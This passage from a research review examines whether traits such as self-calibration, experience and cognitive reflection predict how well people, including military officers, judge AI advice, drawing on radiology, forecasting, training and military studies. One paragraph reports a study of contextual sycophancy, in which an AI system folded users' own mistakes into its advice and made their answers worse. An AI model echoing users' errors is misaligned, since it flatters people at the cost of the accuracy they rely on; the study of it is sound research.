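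In a revised analysis of all 227 radiologists in the data, the effect of self-calibration is much smaller. At equal accuracy, being one standard deviation better calibrated was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). The two versions are not strictly comparable, because the revision measures the traits over 15 diagnostic tasks and the original used two. Martin reports 16 variants of the revised analysis, with different subsets of radiologists, definitions and reference diagnoses. The estimate was in the expected direction in all 16 but statistically significant in only seven. Some of the other nine used far fewer radiologists, so they were less likely to detect a small effect.

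The result that matters most for selection comes from testing self-calibration without accuracy in the model. Its association with the gain from AI then disappears (−0.01 points, p = 0.96). The published coefficients imply that accurate radiologists were also much better calibrated, with a correlation of roughly 0.7. A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated than average would therefore tend to be about 0.7 standard deviations more accurate, and accurate people gain less from AI:

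0.49 − 0.7 × 0.69 ≈ 0

Part of that correlation comes from how self-calibration is measured. If most people are overconfident, anyone who answers more questions correctly at the same level of confidence has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. A service that screened only for self-calibration would therefore choose officers who were better at the task, but it should not expect them to benefit more from AI than the people it rejected.

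### Experience as a predictor

A personnel board is more likely to have a record of an officer's years of service than of her self-calibration. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested whether information such as years of experience identifies who benefits from AI assistance. The study used 140 radiologists from the same chest X-ray experiment and measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

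The effect of AI varied widely among the radiologists. A perfect predictor would have divided them into a half whose error fell by 0.47 points and a half whose error rose by 0.36. The researchers tried to predict the effect from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools. Error fell by 0.07 points in the group predicted to gain more and by 0.09 in the group predicted to gain less. None of the three characteristics predicted the effect on its own either.

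Readers' skill without AI also did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it, but it did predict their accuracy with AI. The best readers were still the best after everyone had assistance. An armed force that wants accurate decisions can therefore still select for skill at the task.

Yu and colleagues also show how easily a service could misjudge which officers benefit from AI. Suppose officers assess ten plans without AI and then the same ten with it. An officer who misread three by chance the first time will probably do better the second time, whatever the AI contributes, so the officers who scored lowest without AI will seem to gain the most. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same X-rays, lower skill was strongly associated with greater improvement (p < 0.001). The relationship was no longer significant when they used separate sets of patients for the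 two measurements. Martin and Caplin's team also used separate sets.

The two radiology papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. Yu's team did not test self-calibration, and in Martin's larger sample, accuracy alone also did not quite reach significance as a predictor of the gain from AI assistance (p = 0.052). When he ran his model on a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither accuracy nor self-calibration was significant. A service could not expect to see an effect in one headquarters if it is too small to show up reliably among 140 professionals.

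Lacking a good predictor, Yu's team recommends measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on cases that represent the patients they will see. For a staff post, the work sample of machine-drafted plans proposed earlier could measure each officer's response to AI if the officer also worked on comparable plans without it.

### Self-confidence when the advice is a plan

The tasks with faces and X-rays call for a single probability, but a staff officer usually receives a document. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* used a task closer to staff work, though a civilian one. Participants wrote plans for events such as a one-day staff retreat and could ask for an AI-written plan. As the previous section noted, their reliance on that plan was largely unrelated to demographics or attitudes to AI.

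People who were more confident in their own planning asked for the AI's plan less often and copied less of it when they had it. The effect on copying was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between their plans and the AI's fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence.

The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who asked for the plan included the missing step 15 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people who planned alone. A second experiment with 300 people assigned the advice at random and removed three steps. People who saw the AI's plan included the missing steps 18 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who did not, so seeing the plan caused some of the omissions. Seeing it also made plans more complete overall. Self-confidence was unrelated to including the missing step in the first experiment, but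 in the second, confident people included more of the missing steps. Some of their confidence was evidently justified, so a service should not screen for modesty. A confident officer who plans well ought to change more of the AI's draft than an officer who plans poorly and lacks confidence.

### Self-calibration as a trait or a state

Selecting staff for self-calibration makes sense if it is a lasting trait that carries over between tasks. Research on confidence partly supports this assumption. *Metacognition and self-concept* reviews evidence that some people are consistently more confident than others across many kinds of test, whatever their results. *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?* also found a stable confidence factor when people rated their certainty after each answer.

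Confidence is a trait, but self-calibration also depends on accuracy, which changes with the task. An officer who is always about 75 percent confident will be overconfident in a job where she is right 60 percent of the time and underconfident in one where she is right 90 percent of the time.

Whether people overestimate their performance depends on the type of question, even when difficulty is similar. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people solved 62 percent of the reflection puzzles and answered 66 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly. They believed they had solved 80 percent of the puzzles but only 59 percent of the questions. The puzzles invite wrong answers that feel right to the people who give them. A fluent plan with a hidden flaw is probably more like the puzzles, so screening officers with a general knowledge quiz could miss those who would be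 overconfident when vetting plans.

The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes research in which overconfidence often shrank or vanished when the questions were a random sample of those people meet in ordinary life rather than a set of tricky ones. Caplin's team discarded photographs that nearly everyone judged correctly. This was sensible for an experiment, but it may have made participants look more overconfident than they would be at the door of a bar. A selection test made up of hard cases could likewise make officers look more overconfident than they would be in practice.

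Self-calibration also changes with learning. In *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning*, people who learned both a procedure and the concepts behind it began overconfident on one set of tasks and finished neither over- nor underconfident. People who learned only the procedure stayed overconfident. Both groups were overconfident again on new tasks at a delayed test, so the improvement did not last or generalize.

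Reliance shifts over months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots at first and 12 percent by the second year. They may have come to know the tool and themselves better, or they may have grown complacent. Radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

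A self-calibration score from one test is therefore weak grounds for choosing someone for a different job. It would be more useful to collect confidence ratings during a work sample for the post itself, where they take a few seconds per answer. However, a candidate who expects to get about 70 percent right can earn a nearly perfect self-calibration score by writing "70 percent" beside every answer. The Brier score is a better measure because it also rewards candidates for being surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

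## Trials of training and feedback, and whether they narrow individual gaps

Self-calibration can improve with practice, so a service may be able to teach some of the skills it would otherwise select for. But a course that improves everyone's judgement may leave the differences between people as wide as before, in which case selection would be just as useful as without the course.

### Three effects of training

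Training can raise a group's average performance, shrink the spread between its members, or weaken the link between a trait and performance. The table gives invented Brier scores for two analysts, Reed and Cole, before training and after each of three courses. Lower scores are better.

| | Reed (high Raven's score) | Cole (low Raven's score) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
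| After a lesson on base rates | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| After coaching on common mistakes | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| After learning a fixed checklist | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The lesson on base rates helps both analysts equally, so picking Reed over Cole gains a service as much as it did before. The coaching mostly helps Cole, who makes more of the common mistakes. Raven's matrices would still identify the better analyst, but the choice matters less. The checklist helps Cole and gets in Reed's way. The gap is as wide as ever, but Raven's now points to the wrong person. (In a large group, a course like this would more likely weaken the correlation than reverse it.)

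A researcher who compared only the averages could not tell these courses apart. All three would justify training, but only the coaching and the checklist would weaken the case for selecting people by their Raven's scores.

### A one-hour course in forecasting

The Good Judgment Project, the research group that outperformed its rivals in IARPA's first tournament, tested a short course in each of four years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. The project gave new forecasters reasoning tests and then randomly assigned them to take the course or not. Both groups could see their scores and rankings throughout, so the trials measured what training added to feedback.

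The course never took more than an hour. It covered base rates, historical trends, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common errors such as hindsight bias. In the first year, another group instead learned scenario thinking, including how to question assumptions and work out best and worst cases. The project modelled this version on existing training for intelligence analysts. It merged the two versions in the second year and later added lessons on political reasoning, such as identifying who holds power and what they want.

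Chang and colleagues illustrate base rates with the weapons estimates made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the time, eight of 194 countries, about 4 percent, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13 percent, and counting only Middle Eastern countries raises it to 17 percent. Specific evidence could justify a much higher estimate for Iraq, but a forecaster who starts at 17 percent has to ask whether the evidence is strong enough. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had done so.

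The table shows the results. The last two columns give the standard deviation of forecasters' accuracy after adjusting for which questions they answered.

| Season | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement | Spread, untrained | Spread, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10 percent | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11 percent | 0.28 | 0.23 |
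| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6 percent | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7 percent | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Trained forecasters were significantly more accurate every year. (The paper's text swaps the two groups for the final season, but its tables show that the trained group did better.) Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which could make the course look more effective than it was if it discouraged weaker forecasters. However, Mellers and colleagues report that only 7 percent of participants dropped out in the first season and 3 percent in the second.

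The yearly figures combine newcomers with returning forecasters, who stayed in the same group and so may have taken the course more than once. Among newcomers alone, the improvement was 10, 3 and 7 percent in the last three seasons. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, partly because the groups were small. For returning forecasters, the improvement was 13 percent in the second season and 9 percent in the third. A service that gave the course only once, when officers took up their posts, might therefore gain less than the yearly figures suggest.

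*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the project's 2014 paper on the first two seasons, reports that training improved both calibration and resolution. Better calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen closer to 70 percent of the time. Better resolution means the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a fall in overconfidence. This is encouraging for reliance on AI, because Caplin's simulation only assumed that people could overcome their miscalibration. However, these forecasters were not deciding whether to overrule an AI system.

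It is less clear which parts of the course helped. In the final season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts they explained with comparison classes (similar past cases, which supply a base rate) had a better average score (0.17) than those they explained without citing any principle (0.37). The political principles showed no overall benefit. But forecasters chose which principles to cite, and questions with an obvious set of past cases may be easier. Forecasts linked to post-mortems had the worst scores, probably because people conduct post-mortems after they have been wrong.

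### What practice added

Chang and colleagues measured practice as the number of forecasts a person made per question. People who made more forecasts were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for training and ability. In the first and third seasons, the training seems to have worked partly by getting people to revisit their questions more often. This accounted for only about 0.02 of the trained group's advantage, which was 0.12 in the first season and 0.08 or 0.09 in the third.

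This is weak evidence that practice helps, because people who update often also benefit from newer information. The project also did not randomly assign people to forecast more often, so keener people may have been better forecasters for other reasons.

Returning forecasters offer a cleaner comparison because they had already spent a season making forecasts and seeing their scores. Those without training did no better than untrained newcomers. Both groups averaged 0.39 in the second season, and in the third the returning forecasters did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). The project had moved its top 2 percent into separate teams, but losing them would worsen a group's average by only about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to hide a large benefit from practice and feedback.

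### Effects on the gaps between forecasters

The spread columns in the table suggest that training did little to bring forecasters closer together. In the first season, the spread was 14 percent smaller among people who took the probability course and 18 percent smaller among those who took the scenario course. In later seasons it was between zero and 8 percent smaller, differences that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

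The link between ability and accuracy followed a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues combined Raven's, the CRT and numeracy into one ability score. In the first season, each extra point was associated with a 0.04 improvement in accuracy among untrained forecasters, 0.02 among those who took the probability course and 0.01 among those who took the scenario course. Only the scenario result was statistically significant. They suggest that the most able trained forecasters may have been close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

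In the next three seasons, ability mattered about as much with training as without it. With five such tests over the four years, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck is 23 percent, so the scenario result is weak evidence that training can replace ability.

These trials were also too small to rule out that training weakened the link between ability and accuracy. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in that correlation from 0.2 to 0.1, and about 380 in each group to detect a drop from 0.2 to zero. The largest of Chang's analyses of ability and training covered 348 people in total. The three later estimates were all close to zero, which is somewhat reassuring, but the safest reading is that the course raised average accuracy and had no demonstrated effect on who did best.

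Chang and colleagues had expected forecasters with higher ability to benefit more from training, which would have widened the gaps. They found no sign of that either. A service could therefore select and train staff without one undoing the other. The forecasters had an average age of 41 in the later seasons, and two-thirds had some graduate education, so the result may carry over to experienced officers better than results from student samples. But officers who already know the scenario methods used in intelligence training might gain less from being taught them again.

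### How long the benefits last

In all four seasons, trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the start and the end of the season, so less than an hour of teaching was still associated with better forecasts about nine months later. But the forecasters were using the lessons regularly, which an officer between exercises may not do.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single session could reduce common biases, and measured them again at least two months later. Some participants watched a training video, while others played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. *Debiasing Decisions* gives these minimum reductions in bias:

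| Training | Immediately afterwards | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32 percent | 24 percent |
| Video | 19 percent | 19 percent |

The game initially worked better than the video but lost some of its effect, while the video's smaller effect held steady. The benefits also appeared on types of problem that the training had not covered. But two months of follow-up is much shorter than a typical posting, and the study measured performance on problems designed to reveal bias. Someone who avoids a known bias on such a test can still misjudge a plan.

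Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested one of the games with business school students. It targeted confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Students played it either before or after an unannounced exercise in one of their courses, in which they had to decide whether a racing team should compete. Racing was the worse choice, and students who had already played the game chose it less often and wrote fewer arguments in favour of it.

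The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the students' grades, work experience and cognitive reflection, so it did not arise simply because the trained students were more reflective. But controlling for reflection does not test whether less reflective students gained more from the game, so the result does not show whether the game narrowed the gap between reflective and impulsive students.

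### Two years of constant feedback

All the forecasters in the tournament saw their scores and rankings, whether or not they took the course. Mellers and colleagues report that ability appeared to matter less over time during the first two seasons, yet the best and worst forecasters stayed far apart.

Raven's scores correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50 (p = 0.01 for the difference). Comparing the first and last 30 or 40 questions gave similar results. Mellers and colleagues had proposed this comparison to test whether practice makes differences in intelligence matter less, and the drop is consistent with that.

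But nobody forecast without feedback, so the fall could have another cause. Some of the alternatives can be roughly checked:

- Later accuracy scores may have been noisier. To explain the whole fall, their reliability would have had to drop to about a fifth of its earlier level, which is unlikely.
- Mellers and colleagues describe no adjustment for who was trained or in a team. Those conditions explained about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy (0.34²). If all of that had been extra noise in the later scores, it would have lowered the correlation only from 0.22 to about 0.21.
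- The researchers excluded the top 2 percent of first-season forecasters. Removing people for their early accuracy would tend to weaken the early correlation, so it cannot easily explain why the later one was lower. The main results were also the same with these people included.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Teammates shared articles and reasoning, so people who found the problems difficult could borrow from those who didn't. Some forecasters who had worked alone in the first season joined teams in the second. People also chose their own questions, and weaker forecasters may have learned to stick to subjects they knew. The last 50 questions may also have depended less on the pattern-finding that Raven's measures.

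The four-season results give only mixed support for a general decline in the importance of ability. The shares of variance Chang and colleagues report imply that their combined ability score correlated with accuracy at about 0.24 in the first season and 0.20 in the second, when three-quarters of the forecasters were returning. But the test statistic printed beside the first season's share implies a correlation of about 0.32, which would make the decline larger.

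After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. They had answered only about 15 questions on average. On the remaining 174 questions, the two groups still differed by an average of 0.54 standard-score units.

One unit is the standard deviation of people's scores on a single question. Forecasters' averages over many questions vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.29 units, so the gap between the two groups was nearly two standard deviations of those averages. Lucky early guesses cannot explain the gap, because the researchers measured it on later questions.

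Stable skill is one explanation for the gap, but working conditions and habits may also have contributed. Team members and trained forecasters were more accurate, and the best 100 probably included more of them. People who update their forecasts often at the start probably keep doing so, and someone who rarely logs in has little chance to learn from a leaderboard. The gap therefore shows that differences in performance lasted, but not that they were differences in ability.

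The gap does not prove that feedback failed, either. Standard scores compare people with one another, so they cannot show an improvement that everyone shared. They can also hide a shrinking spread. If the differences between people's Brier scores halved, the standard deviation on each question would halve too, and the gap would still be 0.54. The result does show that the weakest forecasters did not catch up with the best relative to everyone else.

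The two findings are compatible because Raven's scores never explained much of the gap. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in accuracy, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1 percent. Ability could therefore lose most of its influence while the spread stayed almost unchanged, as it did with Reed and Cole's checklist. If experience does weaken the link between ability and accuracy, a reasoning test would be most useful for choosing people who will be new to the work, and a track record would be more useful for everyone else.

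### Payment and feedback with an unreliable chatbot

Forecasters in the tournament learned how accurate they were, but they had no AI adviser. In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave feedback to some people who had one. They recruited 450 participants online to solve the same reflection puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. A randomly chosen 238 earned 20 cents and a chance of a $20 prize for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

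| | Payment and feedback | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 92.2 percent | 87.6 percent |
| Rejected wrong advice | 42.3 percent | 20.0 percent |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 81.0 percent | 68.5 percent |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 45.5 percent | 30.7 percent |
| Correct on one puzzle without the chatbot | 64.2 percent | 42.4 percent |

Payment and feedback led people to reject twice as much wrong advice and follow slightly more of the right advice. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to 34.5. That is much more than any trait in these experiments would predict, but people still followed most of the wrong advice.

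This also raises the level of AI accuracy above which checking stops being worthwhile. By the calculation used for Study 1, people who behaved like the group without payment or feedback would do better to accept everything if the AI was right more than 62 percent of the time. For people who behaved like the group with both, the threshold is about 84 percent. With a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, even they would do better to accept all its advice, unless accepting a bad answer did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

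Part of the improvement came from better puzzle-solving rather than better handling of advice. On the one puzzle people solved without the chatbot, accuracy rose by 22 points, more than the 15-point rise on puzzles where the chatbot was set to give wrong answers. People who try harder solve more puzzles, which also helps them spot wrong answers.

Participants received either both payment and feedback or neither, so the study cannot show the effect of feedback alone. Payment could have made people more careful from the first puzzle, while feedback could help only from the second. Comparing people's first puzzles with their later ones would give some indication of feedback's effect, but Shaw and Nave do not report that comparison in their main text. A better design would add a group with only payment and a group with only feedback.

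After feedback, people seem to have checked the chatbot's answers more carefully. Feedback showed people the chatbot errors they had followed, which could have made them distrust it in general. The results rule this out, because general distrust would also have reduced their use of correct advice, and that use increased.

It is also unclear whether differences between people with different traits persisted. Shaw and Nave report the effects of fluid intelligence, need for cognition and trust separately for their first two studies, but their main text includes the third only in the pooled results. Payment and feedback helped both people who consulted the chatbot at least twice and those who consulted it once or never, and a test of whether the gains differed was inconclusive. Among the more frequent users, accuracy was still 44 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong,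 compared with 50 points without payment and feedback.

An officer seldom learns within seconds whether accepting a plan was right, and may never learn if nobody carried out the plan. A headquarters could provide feedback like Shaw and Nave's in exercises, using machine-drafted plans with known errors. But Shaw and Nave tested people while the payments and feedback continued, so they did not show that better habits would last once both stopped.

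### Courses in using AI

Several recent trials have taught people about AI instead of scoring their decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which an AI system incorporated users' mistakes into its advice, which made the advice and the users' final answers worse. A course in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to repeat a user's wrong rankings outright. It did not stop other errors from entering the advice, and Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training alone may not be enough.

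Advice is most useful when the adviser's mistakes differ from one's own. If an officer describes a plan she favours and then asks an AI to assess it, the answer may repeat her errors in a better-written form. Calibrated reliance would then require skill in asking for advice as well as in judging it. A course could teach officers to request an independent plan before revealing their own, but better system design might protect more officers.

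Results from schools and universities appear mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The two findings may not conflict, since a student can learn to ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer. In medicine, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also receive AI literacy training.

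Changing the interface is an alternative to training people, but it can shift reliance without improving it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with several interfaces, the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Its figures imply that people rejected 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. The interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to a correct answer, participants would have been right 64 percent of the time, below the AI's 75 percent.

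Professional experience gives some, but far from complete, protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
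|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed by less than three points when the suggestions were right and by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A headquarters could therefore see few differences between its officers while a tool was working well and discover large ones when it failed. Introducing a tool with a run of easy successes might make this worse, but the experiment did not test that, because every group saw the ten correct suggestions.

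None of these results shows whether people with particular traits gain more from training in using AI. A brief search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that reports this, but a fuller search might find one. The sample sizes calculated for the forecasting course suggest that a trial would need several hundred participants to detect even a large difference in who benefits.

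## Evidence on military personnel and military selection tests

Most participants in the experiments described so far were civilians. A few studies have used military tasks, and fewer have used military personnel. These studies show that reliance on AI varies between groups and with how a system presents its advice, but they provide almost no evidence on whether actively open-minded thinking (AOT), cognitive reflection or numeracy explains any of that variation.

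### Knowledge of AI and acceptance of its advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI accept more of its advice in a military task. The 9,000 participants came from the general public, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile.

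After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants faced ten harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

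Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

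The percentages look low because the advice often agreed with the participant's first answer. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the AI would have disagreed with a participant in about half of the rounds. If participants switched only when the AI disagreed, those in the middle of the index switched in about half of the disagreements and those at the top in about a third.

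These figures combine switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one, but a result in the appendix separates them. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is encouraging for training, because people can be taught about AI. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people with a strong AI background may differ in other ways, including general ability. The index also predicted very little about which individuals switched, even in a model that included age, education, politics and practice scores (pseudo-R² of about 0.01).

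People who did better in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn did not measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT), cognitive reflection or numeracy.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with the 702 people from the earlier public sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

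| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Switched when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5 percent | 11.7 percent |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6 percent | 11.4 percent |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Calibrated reliance includes adjusting to what is known about a system's reliability, so the second result is a good sign for officers who receive such information.

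Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that West Point's military and AI education accounts for the difference, but their model gives that explanation little support. Although cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Neither did trust in AI, practice accuracy, age or sex.

The two groups differed in more than education. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and the cadets answered three years later for a small amount of course credit. In a task with two answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, so many members of the public may not have understood the task or tried hard at it. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds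 give only a crude measure of skill and effort.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of trials respectively. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. They say that in these trials the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should happen in about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. But the public sample has 1,592 trials, which is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, about 1,580. If the count included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, anyone who kept a correct answer in those rounds would appear to have rejected correct advice.

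Like the earlier experiment, this one included no measure of AOT, cognitive reflection or numeracy. It was also too small to detect weak effects reliably. With 236 people, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.18, but AOT's correlation with accuracy in the first forecasting tournament was 0.10.

### Serving personnel in Israel, Australia, Britain and the United States

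The largest military study points towards underreliance. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of an AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

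Shereshevsky found no evidence that participants deferred to the machine, though he cautions that this is a single study. He compared responses to machine and human advice, not to right and wrong advice. Approving fewer strikes on a machine's word is underreliance if the machine is as accurate as the human officers, but good judgement if it is less accurate. The abstract attributes some of the variation in trust to "individual predispositions" but does not mention any of the thinking traits.

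People may behave differently in war than in an experiment. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected combatants, reportedly approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage of the paper quoted in a reader's comment under the Schneier post. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set that level, an operator's traits can affect the outcome less.

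*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in Australia in which 81 officer cadets watched short films and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often cadets made the correct decision.

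Correct labels could have helped the cadets. In one set of higher-resolution films, the published coefficients imply that they decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29 percent when the person held a camera. Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and suggest that this warning may have led them to ignore the labels. But only 81 people took part, and even the most precise estimate is consistent with correct labels having raised the odds of a right decision by half compared with the average film. The article reports no trait measures.

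Surveys of senior officers have measured trust rather than reliance. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Lushenko also cites a 2025 survey by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers' attitudes depended on largely similar considerations. Officers say they would trust better systems more, but neither survey tested whether they could recognise when a good system gave a bad recommendation.

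British military medics came closer to making a real choice in an October 2025 trial under In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers first measured each medic's triage priorities, such as whether to treat an attacker before a victim. The medics then reviewed decisions by an AI system that did or did not share their priorities, and said whether they would delegate to it. Researchers presented the system as a medic and told participants only afterwards that it was an AI.

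Dstl, the British defence laboratory that ran the trial, describes the design but gives no results. Even good results would not show who relies well on AI, because the researchers chose scenarios with no correct answer. A medic might delegate to a system with the same priorities because it is a sensible choice or only because the medic likes being agreed with.

The largest gap in the evidence is on staff work itself. An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, used AI in mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. The experiment appears to have assessed the AI's output rather than how well individual officers judged that output.

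### What armed forces already test

Armed forces already hold test scores for most of their people. Anyone who enlists in the US military takes the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which combines two tests of mathematics with two of vocabulary and reading. The score is a percentile that compares the applicant with a national sample of young adults, and it largely measures general ability.

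Methods for selecting officers vary. West Point and many university officer programmes consider college entrance exams and grades. The US Air Force gives many of its officer candidates the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test, which covers verbal and quantitative reasoning, situational judgement and, for aircrew, skills such as reading instruments. The British Army's selection board includes a planning exercise in which candidates work out a solution to a fictional emergency and defend it under questioning. The British exercise is the most like staff work, and an assessor could adapt it by giving candidates machine-drafted plans, some sound and some flawed, and asking what they would change.

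The US Army also measures personality with the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS). Applicants pick which of two statements describes them better, and a computer chooses later pairs based on their earlier answers. Its scales cover traits related to open-mindedness, such as curiosity, but AOT is a narrower trait.

The most thorough assessment comes much later in a career. In 2020 the Army began giving lieutenant colonels who were competing for battalion command several days of tests at Fort Knox, Kentucky. They took reasoning, personality and fitness tests, completed a writing exercise, and answered questions from a panel that could not see them. Peers and subordinates also rated them. A programme like this could add an hour-long test of how well candidates judge AI advice much more easily than a recruiting station could.

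### The revised validity of ability tests

The ability tests already in use may predict performance less well than psychologists long believed. For decades, the standard estimate of their validity across civilian jobs was 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. Under the old estimate, an employer who takes the top fifth of candidates would expect them to perform at about the 76th percentile on average. Under the new one, the employer would expect about the 67th.

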